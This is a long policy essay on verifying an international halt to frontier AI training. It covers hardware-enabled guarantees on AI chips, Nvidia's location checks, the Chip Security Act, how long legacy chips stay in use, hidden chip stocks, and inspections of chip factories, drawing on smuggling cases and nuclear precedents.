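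A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would be used to inspect the computations an AI chip runs. All data entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through a second processor in the same enclosure, called the guarantee processor.

The owner might declare that a job will run a certain approved model and use no more than 10²² FLOP. The guarantee processor would check the model's hash, count the operations and keep a record. It would also sign the data its chip sent out, so that other guarantee processors could recognise it and avoid counting shared work twice. At the end, it would sign a statement that the job had matched the declaration. The inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model or the customers' data.

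In principle, a flexHEG could also prove that no secret training run had taken place on the chips, if its records accounted for everything they had done. The records would have to be nearly complete, though. In 30 days, the 100,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, so leaving just 1 percent unexplained would allow a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from interfering. Sensors would detect an attempt to open it, and the device would then erase its keys or blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that every government can study them. Open designs would help, but they would not prove that the factory had followed them. Cankaya's example of a chip sabotaged through its chemistry applies to guarantee processors too.

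FlexHEGs would offer the most useful evidence for verifying a halt, but they are still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version can work, though they say early ones may have weaker security and handle only simple rules. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

Existing security features fall far short of this. H100s can create a protected area for data and sign a report about the software running there. But according to Ansari, this protection does not yet cover jobs that use several AI chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia has said a later generation will support larger jobs.

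### Why a state is harder to stop than a smuggler

Smugglers want to make money, so a security feature succeeds against them if defeating it costs more than the chip is worth. An H100 was worth about $30,000 in 2025. Smugglers also risk arrest, and their customers need chips that keep working without much expert help.

A government that wanted to break a training halt would value success far more. It could own the chips legally, take them apart in its own laboratories and practise for years without local police interrupting. If it also controlled a chip factory, it could add a weakness to every chip before the security features were switched on.

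Ansari groups possible attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly look for software weaknesses, and manufacturers already have good defences against such attacks. Well-funded criminal groups might attack some chips physically. States can use specialised equipment to examine and alter the circuits. RAND found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because Nvidia designed them to keep cloud customers' data separate from one another.

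Physical attacks are slow, and Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would alter thousands of chips one at a time. But 1,000 H100s would be enough for a banned training run, as would 250 newer chips that were each four times as fast. A state might manage to alter that many. It might also find a flaw that let it unlock every chip of the same design with little extra work. Intel's SGX feature was meant to protect data even from a computer's owner, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

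Ansari therefore recommends chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals to detect whether a government has opened a container, not to stop it from doing so. The approach could work for AI chips if inspectors regularly examined a sample and sometimes cut one open. Governable chips would still need inspectors with physical access, so they would not remove a burden that many of their supporters hope to reduce. Evidence of tampering would also be of little use in an open breakout, because everyone would already know about the violation.

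### When the features could ship

Manufacturers can change firmware fairly late in production, but they have to fix a die's design years in advance. Nvidia's current generations are Blackwell and the newer Rubin. The next, Feynman, is due in 2028. If work began in December 2026, the rough timetable would be:

| Change | Lead time | What it could add | Earliest Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | One to two months | Location checks or simple licences | Blackwell and Rubin |
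| Circuit board | Months for a small extra controller; longer for changes to memory | A record of the models that a chip loads | Later Rubin chips or Feynman |
| Die | More than two years | Licensing circuits inside the chip | Late Feynman chips at best |

These times cover only changes to the product, and a full verification system would take longer. For location checks, manufacturers would also have to set up landmarks, and regulators would have to write rules. Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year for all of this. Al Ramiah and colleagues give a similar figure for licensing through firmware.

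The change to the circuit board could provide evidence of how a chip is used without requiring a new die. An extra controller could calculate a hash each time the chip loaded a model's weights. It would record few different hashes during inference, when the chip loads the same weights repeatedly, but a rapidly growing number during training, when the weights keep changing. This would help distinguish training from inference, as a halt requires, though an owner might find ways to disguise the pattern.

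Changes to the die would probably miss the first Feynman chips. Even if Nvidia knew now exactly what to build, two years of work starting in December 2026 would last until the end of 2028. Customers would then need time to start using the new chips. About a year passed between the release of the first Blackwell chips and the first models trained on them.

Ansari's review mostly grades how mature each mechanism is, without giving dates. It classes software-based location checks and licences that use existing security features as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no basic research. FlexHEGs, built-in operation counters and licences that could withstand attacks by a state all require research and development first.

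Ansari's dates come from a CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, who expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in December 2026, the new chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Eighteen months looks optimistic for any feature that needs a new die, since changing the die alone takes more than two years.

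Neither estimate leaves much time for research into security that could withstand a state. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for that research. If it had to finish before the four years of producing new chips could begin, the first chips that a rival government could rely on would arrive between late 2032 and late 2035. Companies could shorten the wait by designing chips while the research continued, but they would risk building in a method that turned out to be insecure.

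FlexHEG-style enclosures could arrive sooner because they go around a chip instead of inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that an enclosure that only verifies location would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. A version that also checked the chip's computations would have to follow far more complicated rules.

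The timetable weakens the argument for keeping factories open to make checkable chips. Companies could add firmware, and perhaps enclosures, to existing chips. New production is needed mainly for features inside the die, which are also the slowest to arrive. If a halt began in 2027, factories would spend at least the first year or two making chips without those features. Governments would need another reason to keep factories open during that time, such as demand for inference.

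Waiting is also risky. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may no longer be so concentrated by the time the mechanisms are ready. While a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, governments can impose a new feature through those companies. If China builds a larger supply chain of its own, governments will need Chinese manufacturers to adopt the feature too.

### What Nvidia offers today

Engineers have demonstrated a basic form of location verification on H100s, and Nvidia has since developed its own version, which times communication with servers Nvidia runs. It is part of Fleet Intelligence, a free tool Nvidia introduced in 2025. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), data centre owners can also use the tool to monitor their chips' health and check for tampering.

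On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Fleet Intelligence will let customers confirm the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia did not give a starting date or say what would happen to a provider that refused.

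More than 100,000 chips now use the tool, but smugglers may have taken more than four times that many to China in two years. The chips whose owners installed it voluntarily are probably not the ones regulators most need to find. One American server seller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt the tool if doing so helped it get export approval. The new requirement could extend coverage to less willing companies, but it doesn't apply to American providers or to companies that run chips only for themselves.

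Older chips are another gap. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that only Blackwell and Rubin chips support. The experiments with H100s suggest that Nvidia could extend some form of location checking to them, but it has not announced a plan.

### The Chip Security Act

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026.

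The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to introduce the requirement. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It does not have to be part of the chip. The department could choose location signals, but it could also accept inspections or company statements.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the text for calling inspections "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the day. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers a year far too long because AI is improving so fast. The year is only a maximum, so the department could act sooner.

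The bill would not introduce chip licensing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that it forbids kill switches. But the wording the fund quotes only prevents the law from being read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could apparently still add one voluntarily.

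The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions. Still, Nvidia's decision to require its own tool a few weeks later makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible.

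In early December 2026, the bill was still not law. Senators were considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the committee the same day. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export controls in the defence bill several days later.

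### From an export law to a treaty

Avellar and Grunewald hope that export controls will be a chance to test methods for later AI agreements. The controls could give engineers practice at running landmarks and regulators experience with false alarms. But the Chip Security Act would cover only chips that leave the United States or move within and between foreign countries. It would give China no information about the chips in American data centres, or the United States any about the chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

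A training halt also needs a stricter standard of proof than export controls. An export regulator can do a good job by finding large smuggling rings and making smuggling more expensive, but a single hidden cluster could make a halt fail. If a government diverted 1,000 chips from a world stock of 200 million, inspectors who requested chips at random would need about 600,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of choosing a missing one.

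Location checks could cover every chip, but 1,000 chips that stopped responding might not stand out among ordinary failures. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators had to replace about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, about 900,000 of the world's chips would fail each year, and a cheater could report diverted chips as broken. Inspectors would need to see the chips reported as broken, as MIRI's draft treaty would require.

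A treaty would also change who has to trust the equipment. Nvidia makes the chips, installs their keys and runs the servers that time their replies. This suits the American government, which can punish the company if it lies, but Chinese officials have less reason to trust it. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. The regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American experts and the evidence was thin, but a halt might require much the same features.

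Some of this is easy to fix. Chinese inspectors could put their own landmarks near American data centres and time the replies themselves, and American inspectors could do the same in China. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had kept a copy of each chip's secret key.

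## How long old chips would remain

Making governable chips would not change the older chips already in use. The new chips would make a halt easier to verify only as owners gave up the old ones, and that could take longer than designing the new chips.

### A simple model

Suppose the world has 20 units of computing power, all in legacy chips whose ages are spread evenly between zero and five years. Every chip retires at five years, so 4 units disappear each year. Factories can make 10 units a year, and a governable design is ready after two years, about the minimum for a new die.

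| Time since the halt began | Factories run throughout | Factories wait for the new design | Factories stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 legacy | 20 legacy | 20 legacy |
| Year 2 | 32 legacy | 12 legacy | 12 legacy |
| Year 5 | 20 legacy, 30 governable | 30 governable | None |
| Year 7 | 50 governable | 50 governable | None |

If factories run throughout, they make 20 units of legacy chips in the first two years while only 8 retire, so the legacy stock grows by more than half. At year five, legacy chips are still 20 of the 50 units in service, and the last of them retire at year seven. If factories wait, the last legacy chips retire at year five.

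In every case, legacy chips disappear five years after factories stop making them. Making governable chips doesn't bring that date forward, because adding new chips doesn't by itself remove old ones. Continued production provides more computing power in the meantime (32 units at year two, compared with 12), which may be a good reason to allow it, but a government that cares mainly about verification should prefer to wait.

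Freezing production until a new design is ready works only if that design arrives before the old chips are gone. Chips that could withstand tampering by a state may not be ready before late 2032. If a halt began at the end of 2026 and factories waited for those chips, in the model the last legacy chips would retire about a year before any replacements existed. If factories kept running instead, legacy chips would remain in use until at least late 2037.

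### The real stock is much younger

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the supply of AI chips, estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 4 million of them in the last quarter. The computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This is growth of about 2.5 times a year, somewhat slower than the tripling CNAS reports. At Epoch AI's rate, total sales would have passed 31 million by the middle of 2026 and would reach about 49 million by the end of the year.

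Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large data centres had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a higher world total of about 44 million, although some of those sites were still under construction. Fifty million is a reasonable round number for the end of 2026, but it could easily be wrong by several million. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of an estimate's range is typically about twice the bottom.

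With growth this fast, most chips are new. Of the 50 million, about 30 million would be less than a year old, 12 million between one and two years old, and about 1 million over four. The next table repeats the model with these ages. It keeps the five-year life and two-year design time, and holds output at the late-2026 rate of about 40 million H100-equivalents a year. The last row adds a cap that lets factories replace only the chips that retire.

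| Policy | Year 2 (millions) | Year 5 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run throughout | 127 legacy | 80 legacy, 120 governable |
| Factories wait for the new design | 47 legacy | 120 governable |
| Factories stay closed | 47 legacy | None |
| Factories only replace retired chips | 50 legacy | 3 legacy, 47 governable |

If factories run throughout, legacy chips again make up 40 percent of the stock at year five. But there are 80 million of them, 30 million more than when the halt began.

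Closing factories would also reduce the stock of working chips more slowly than the simple model suggests. After four years without production, 30 million of the original 50 million H100-equivalents would still be in service, because they were nearly new when the halt began. In the simple model, only 10 million would remain.

Under the replacement cap, factories would make only about 3 million more legacy H100-equivalents before the new design was ready, because few chips reach retirement age in the first two years. Many more chips would retire later, when governable chips could replace them. If the United States and China could agree on such a cap, they would gain little by closing the factories while they waited for the new design.

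They could also speed up turnover by making owners give up one old H100-equivalent for each new one. If factories had waited, a year's output could replace nearly all the remaining legacy chips, so turnover would finish a little over three years into the halt. If factories had run throughout, it would finish after about four and a half years instead of seven.

### What makes an owner retire a chip

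The five-year life is an assumption, and the evidence for any particular number is weak. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip probably lasts three to six years. If that is right and factories keep running throughout, the last legacy chips would retire between year five and year eight.

Chips usually stop being used to train frontier models before they go out of service. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. But a chip several years old can still be central to AI development. In December 2025, about three years after the H100 came out, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of its generation, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington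 think tank.

Investors' debate over chip lifetimes is mainly about profits, not about when chips break. A company that spreads the cost of its chips over more years reports higher earnings now. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, estimates that large technology companies will understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro considers such fears exaggerated.

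Owners often retire a working chip because a newer one earns more. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that each new generation lowers what customers will pay to use older chips. Newer chips also do more work per watt. In a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity, an old chip takes power that a newer one could use more profitably, so eventually it no longer makes sense to run the old chip.

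A halt would weaken both pressures, especially if it restricted production. Old chips would keep their value without new ones to compete with. Something similar may already be happening. CNAS reported in May 2026 that the main limit on AI companies' growth was shifting from electricity to the supply of chips. An owner with spare power and no new chips to install has little reason to retire old ones.

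Legacy chips would probably stay in use longer under a stricter limit on production. The result for closed factories, that no chips would be left at year five, is almost certainly wrong. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 49 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents would still work after five years. Chips may well fail faster as they age, but MIRI's Aaron Scher has said he knows of no good estimate of how long they take to wear out. Governments that wanted legacy chips gone by a certain date would have to order their retirement.

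### A small share can still be a large number

Scher and colleagues think governments should look for existing chips, and disagree with people who consider this unnecessary because new chips will soon vastly outnumber old ones. They write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". A hidden cluster can do the same work however many chips exist elsewhere. They aim to ensure that no data centre capable of training superintelligence escapes monitoring.

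Fast growth makes the two measures diverge sharply. If output kept growing 2.5-fold each year for the whole five years, which is unlikely, legacy chips would fall to about 5 percent of the world's stock, and turnover would look nearly complete. But there would still be about 260 million H100-equivalents of them, more than five times as many as at the start.

A cheat would need very few chips. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s take two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and if the work divides evenly among more chips, the time falls in proportion:

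| Hidden H100s | Share of a stock of 50 million | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00003% | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 1.2 days |

These times assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Epoch AI uses a slower rate in a similar calculation, and at that rate 10,000 H100s would need almost four days to reach the limit. At either rate, even if 99.98 percent of the world's chips were governable, the remaining 0.02 percent could exceed the limit within a week.

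Legacy chips in a declared data centre do not pose this danger, because inspectors are on site and monitoring equipment is on the cables. Turnover would eventually replace these chips. The owner of a hidden chip is under no pressure to replace it and, if tracking works, could not easily buy a new one. That owner would keep using the chip until it broke, so fleet turnover would not remove the most worrying chips.

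Meanwhile, hidden chips could become more useful as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which gave roughly a sevenfold saving by itself. If the average trend continued for five years, 41 H100s could do what 10,000 could do at the start. This is one of the main reasons the draft also restricts AI research. If those restrictions worked, the danger would slowly fall as hidden chips wore out, but if they failed, better algorithms would add capability much faster than chip failures removed it.

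### The chips that nobody finds

If governments found 98.5 percent of existing chips, as AI Futures Project expects, they would miss about 750,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. In its Plan A scenario, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, so an equally successful search would miss 3 million.

Alexander applies the percentage both to all existing chips and to China's alone. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China still had a tenth of the total in 2029 and hid 1.5 percent of its own chips, a secret project would have about 300,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 3 million for 1.5 percent of all chips. The scenario's hidden project has 500,000, which is between the two.

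Most of the stock should be easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Governments could count those companies' chips from purchase records and then visit the buildings that house them.

The rest would be harder to find. Epoch AI's list of AI clusters, compiled from public sources, covered only 10 to 20 percent of the computing power of the world's AI clusters in early 2025. Its coverage of China was no better. Investigators would need information that only companies and governments have. They would also have to search warehouses and building sites, because chips can take three to six months after delivery to start running. With a three-month delay, about 10 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents would not yet be running at the end of 2026, and a search based on electricity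 use would miss them.

Chip smuggling is the best available test of the 98.5 percent figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is 3.3 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide by then, more than twice the 1.5 percent that Plan A's investigators would miss. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents. Even if investigators located all of these, about 360,000 would still be missing, or 1.8 percent of the world's stock.

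This shows that reaching 98.5 percent would require finding many chips that have already dropped out of the official records. The estimate could still be right, since many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners would declare them if promised an amnesty. Scher is more hopeful, guessing that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, which is 0.02 to 1 percent of a stock of 50 million.

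### How long a hidden project would need

AI Futures Project can accept some missing chips because it expects a secret project to need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them. Replying to readers of Mowshowitz's post, a member of the team said the secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The team estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that the secret project would match top human experts by 2040 without being detected.

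One reader asked whether this modelling allowed for a secret project that rushed to develop a new, brain-like design. The team member answered that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and Plan A gives no obvious reason why they would succeed now. This is a fair argument about what usually happens, but the conclusion still depends on forecasting research that nobody has done yet.

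By MIRI's figures, the scenario's 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 minutes, so the hidden project could grossly violate the draft treaty within an hour. According to AI Futures Project, the same project would pose no decisive threat for a decade. The two groups disagree mainly about how much computation is dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins and a limit that was too high could be disastrous. AI Futures Project compares the hidden project with its lawful rivals, which continue to advance under Plan A. Those rivals would not advance during a training halt, so a ten-year delay would be less reassuring if the halt were meant to last for decades.

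### Collecting and destroying retired chips

A chip that is too old to make money can still train a banned model. Suppose someone evading the halt collected 10,000 retired H100s. If each chip used 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment used as much again, the cluster would draw 20 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $56,000, less than the price of two new H100s. Commercial data centres retire chips because they are inefficient, but that would not deter someone who needed them for only a day or two.

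Article V of MIRI's draft is meant to keep chips from leaving the system. Governments would first locate chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They would then gather all but the smallest clusters in monitored facilities. Even retired chips would stay under control there until the Coalition Technical Body certified their destruction.

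Certifying that a chip was destroyed matters because the easiest way to explain a missing chip would otherwise be to claim it had been destroyed. Inspectors would have to confirm each chip's identity, since an owner could crush a dummy and keep the real one. They would presumably also want to see both the logic die and the memory destroyed, because a secret workshop could reuse either.

If chips were retired after five years, about 30 million H100-equivalents from 2026 would be due for retirement within a single year, or more than 80,000 a day. Losing track of 1 percent of them would leave 300,000 H100-equivalents in unknown hands. Storing the chips under seal would spread out the work of handling them, but a government that left the agreement could break the seals and use the chips again.

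Small owners remain a gap. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, so 625 owners could lawfully hold 10,000 in total. Anyone who quietly bought them all would have enough chips for the run that takes little more than a day, so inspectors would need to watch the second-hand market as well as the data centres.

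## Whether running factories are harder to check than closed ones

Governments would have to search for hidden legacy chips whether or not production continued, but their decision would change what inspectors do at the factories. Inspectors would have to show that every AI chip went where it should if plants kept making them, but only that nobody was making any if plants stopped. Showing that production has stopped is much easier at a plant that has closed completely, but many advanced plants would stay open to make other chips.

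### Counting a running plant's output

Inspectors at a working fab would check whether its capacity is as declared, whether it makes or ships anything unauthorised, and whether new chips contain the agreed mechanisms, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would use cameras, interview employees and audit inventory. Every company in the supply chain would also document its transfers, so inspectors could match one firm's deliveries with the next firm's receipts.

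Dies are easy to count in principle, because every wafer of a given design has the same number. But many don't work, and inspectors can't tell how many just by looking.

Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month for a chip like the H100, with 60 dies on each wafer. This month 70 percent of the dies work, but the plant reports a yield of 69 percent and secretly keeps the difference:

| | What happened | What the plant reports |
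|---|---|---|
| Dies on 10,000 wafers | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Working dies | 420,000 | 414,000 |
| Scrapped dies | 180,000 | 186,000 |
| Working dies sent for packaging | 414,000 | 414,000 |
| Working dies diverted | 6,000 | None |

The reported figures add up, and a yield of 69 percent would not look suspicious because yields can change by a percentage point from month to month. Yet 6,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about two days.

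Inspectors could catch this by taking charge of the scrap. The plant claims to have 186,000 dead dies but has only 180,000 to hand over, so it would have to add 6,000 fakes, or about 3 percent of the pile. If inspectors examined 100 pieces at random and could always recognise a fake, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. They would also have to count the blank wafers coming in, because a plant that processed extra wafers without recording them could keep every good die from them.

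Inspectors would have to see the scrap destroyed, because a die that fails the plant's own standard might still be useful to a secret project. Chipmakers often switch off the faulty parts of a large die and sell the rest.

The stolen dies would also need memory. If each chip takes six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 6,000 chips need 36,000 stacks, and someone would have to hide a loss of about 1.4 percent at the memory plant too. Two companies in different countries would find that hard to arrange. Diverting chips from a packaging plant would be easier because it already has both dies and memory. If the plant received 420,000 good dies, packaged 98 percent of them successfully and reported 97 percent, it would have 4,200 complete, unreported chips.

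The same error matters more as chips become more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. One percent of those TPUs could reach the treaty's limit in about 14 hours.

If governments allowed only governable chips, inspectors would also have to confirm that the plant had printed the approved design. They could check the masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, and cut open some finished chips. These checks should reveal a missing circuit, but probably not the kind of chemical sabotage that Cankaya describes.

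### Where chips go missing today

Most known losses happened after the chips left the factory. Every case of diversion that Epoch AI found involved a middleman, such as a broker or a company posing as the final customer.

The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw, and two other men. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

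The conspirators allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's own auditors, then showed some of them to Commerce Department inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded two of the men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, and that at least half of the chips were diverted.

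Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who appears in the video, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Taiwan has separately indicted nine people over forged export documents, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). Inspectors who relied on company records would be relying partly on people in jobs like these.

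In other cases, the totals don't match. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Journalists have not established where the rest went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An inspectorate with access to both countries' customs records could have spotted the gap early.

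A factory can also supply the wrong party if the customer who orders the chips is acting for someone else. Huawei is thought to have obtained some of its own chips from plants outside China through proxy companies. Counting dies would not reveal this, so inspectors would also have to find out who was behind each order.

These cases show that documents and announced visits are not enough to track chips. Inspectors would have to seal the crates at the packaging plant and be there when the owner opened them. The cases don't show that tracking would fail under a treaty, because Beijing would have promised to help. It currently has little reason to help enforce American export controls, and selling smuggled Nvidia chips is legal inside China. A freeze would cut off the supply of new servers that these smugglers depended on, although they could still trade in old ones.

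### Checking that a plant has stopped

Governments could check much of a complete shutdown without anyone's permission. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this unilateral verification, as opposed to cooperative verification, in which the inspected country helps prove that it is complying. Barnett and colleagues suggest checking closed fabs with satellite images and electricity monitoring. A plant that uses almost no power and receives no deliveries isn't making chips. High power use is harder to interpret, because an owner who hopes to restart production might keep the air filters and machines running. Inspectors could settle the question by visiting and putting seals on the lithography machines.

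However, if the freeze covered only AI chips, inspectors would still have to check running plants, because the same fabs would keep making phone and computer chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a ban "would still rely on some monitoring".

Running fabs are harder to check than closed ones, which weakens the claim by Barnett and colleagues that rival states could easily verify a production moratorium. They gave their top readiness rating to checking closed fabs, not to inspecting the fabs that would keep running under such a moratorium.

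Still, the inspectors would have a simpler job than under tracking. They would look for things that should not be there, such as a mask for an AI chip, and finding one would prove a violation. They would not need to reconcile totals or decide whether a factory had honestly reported a 69 percent yield.

Governments could make checking simpler again by closing the few memory and packaging lines that mainly serve AI chips and leaving the logic fabs open. A determined cheat could get around the closure by designing AI chips that use slower kinds of memory, but those chips would be worse.

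MIRI's draft treaty ends monitoring of a plant once the treaty's technical body has overseen its closure or its conversion to other work. This looks too lenient, because a fab that has converted to phone chips still has most of the machines it would need to convert back. Inspectors should stay at converted fabs.

Inspectors would need to look for secret fabs under either policy. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a covert plant for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If dangerous AI came to need much less computing power, a smaller plant might be enough. They expect that even this plant would be easier to find than a hidden cluster large enough to matter.

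### Missile factories and nuclear sites

The 1987 INF Treaty is the closest precedent for a freeze that lets factories keep making other products. It banned a class of missiles, and for thirteen years inspectors could monitor the gates of plants that had once made them. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had stopped making the banned SS-20 but still made a permitted missile, much as a fab might keep making phone chips.

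The American inspectors there worked mainly at the gate, where they only had to check vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. They did not have to search the workshops. Inspectors would learn far less at a fab's gate. An H100's die measures about 8 square centimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so the 6,000 stolen dies in the earlier example would weigh about 9 kilograms and fit in a rucksack. Inspectors would have to watch the production line, where the most valuable trade secrets are.

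Nuclear safeguards are a better model for a running plant. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place. It also advises companies on designing plants that are easy to inspect, and similar advice could help with fabs still under construction. Nuclear inspectors also face a version of the yield problem, because some material always sticks to the pipes or goes uncounted due to measurement error.

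Inspectors can count chips one by one, which is an advantage over nuclear material. But a chip hidden in a bag is harder to detect, because it doesn't give off radiation that a sensor can pick up, as uranium and plutonium do. A training halt would also require more of the two strongest powers, the United States and China, than nuclear inspections do, because they would have to accept the closest scrutiny. The IAEA's strictest duties apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States and China accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer.

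### China's own factories

In the earlier example, a thief needed help from both a logic fab and a memory plant. China is building both kinds of plant, and a government that wanted to cheat could order them to report matching losses.

It is already unclear where Huawei gets its high-bandwidth memory. The company now ships its own without naming a source, although no Chinese company yet makes it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Memory is also the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with foreign stockpiles and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Inspectors would therefore learn a lot by tracing the memory to its source. They would also need to count bare dies in storage, because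 China can probably make more dies than it has memory for.

Huawei's output is small commercially but large for a training halt. The company aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If 1 percent went missing, that would be 7,500 chips, though each is weaker than Nvidia's best.

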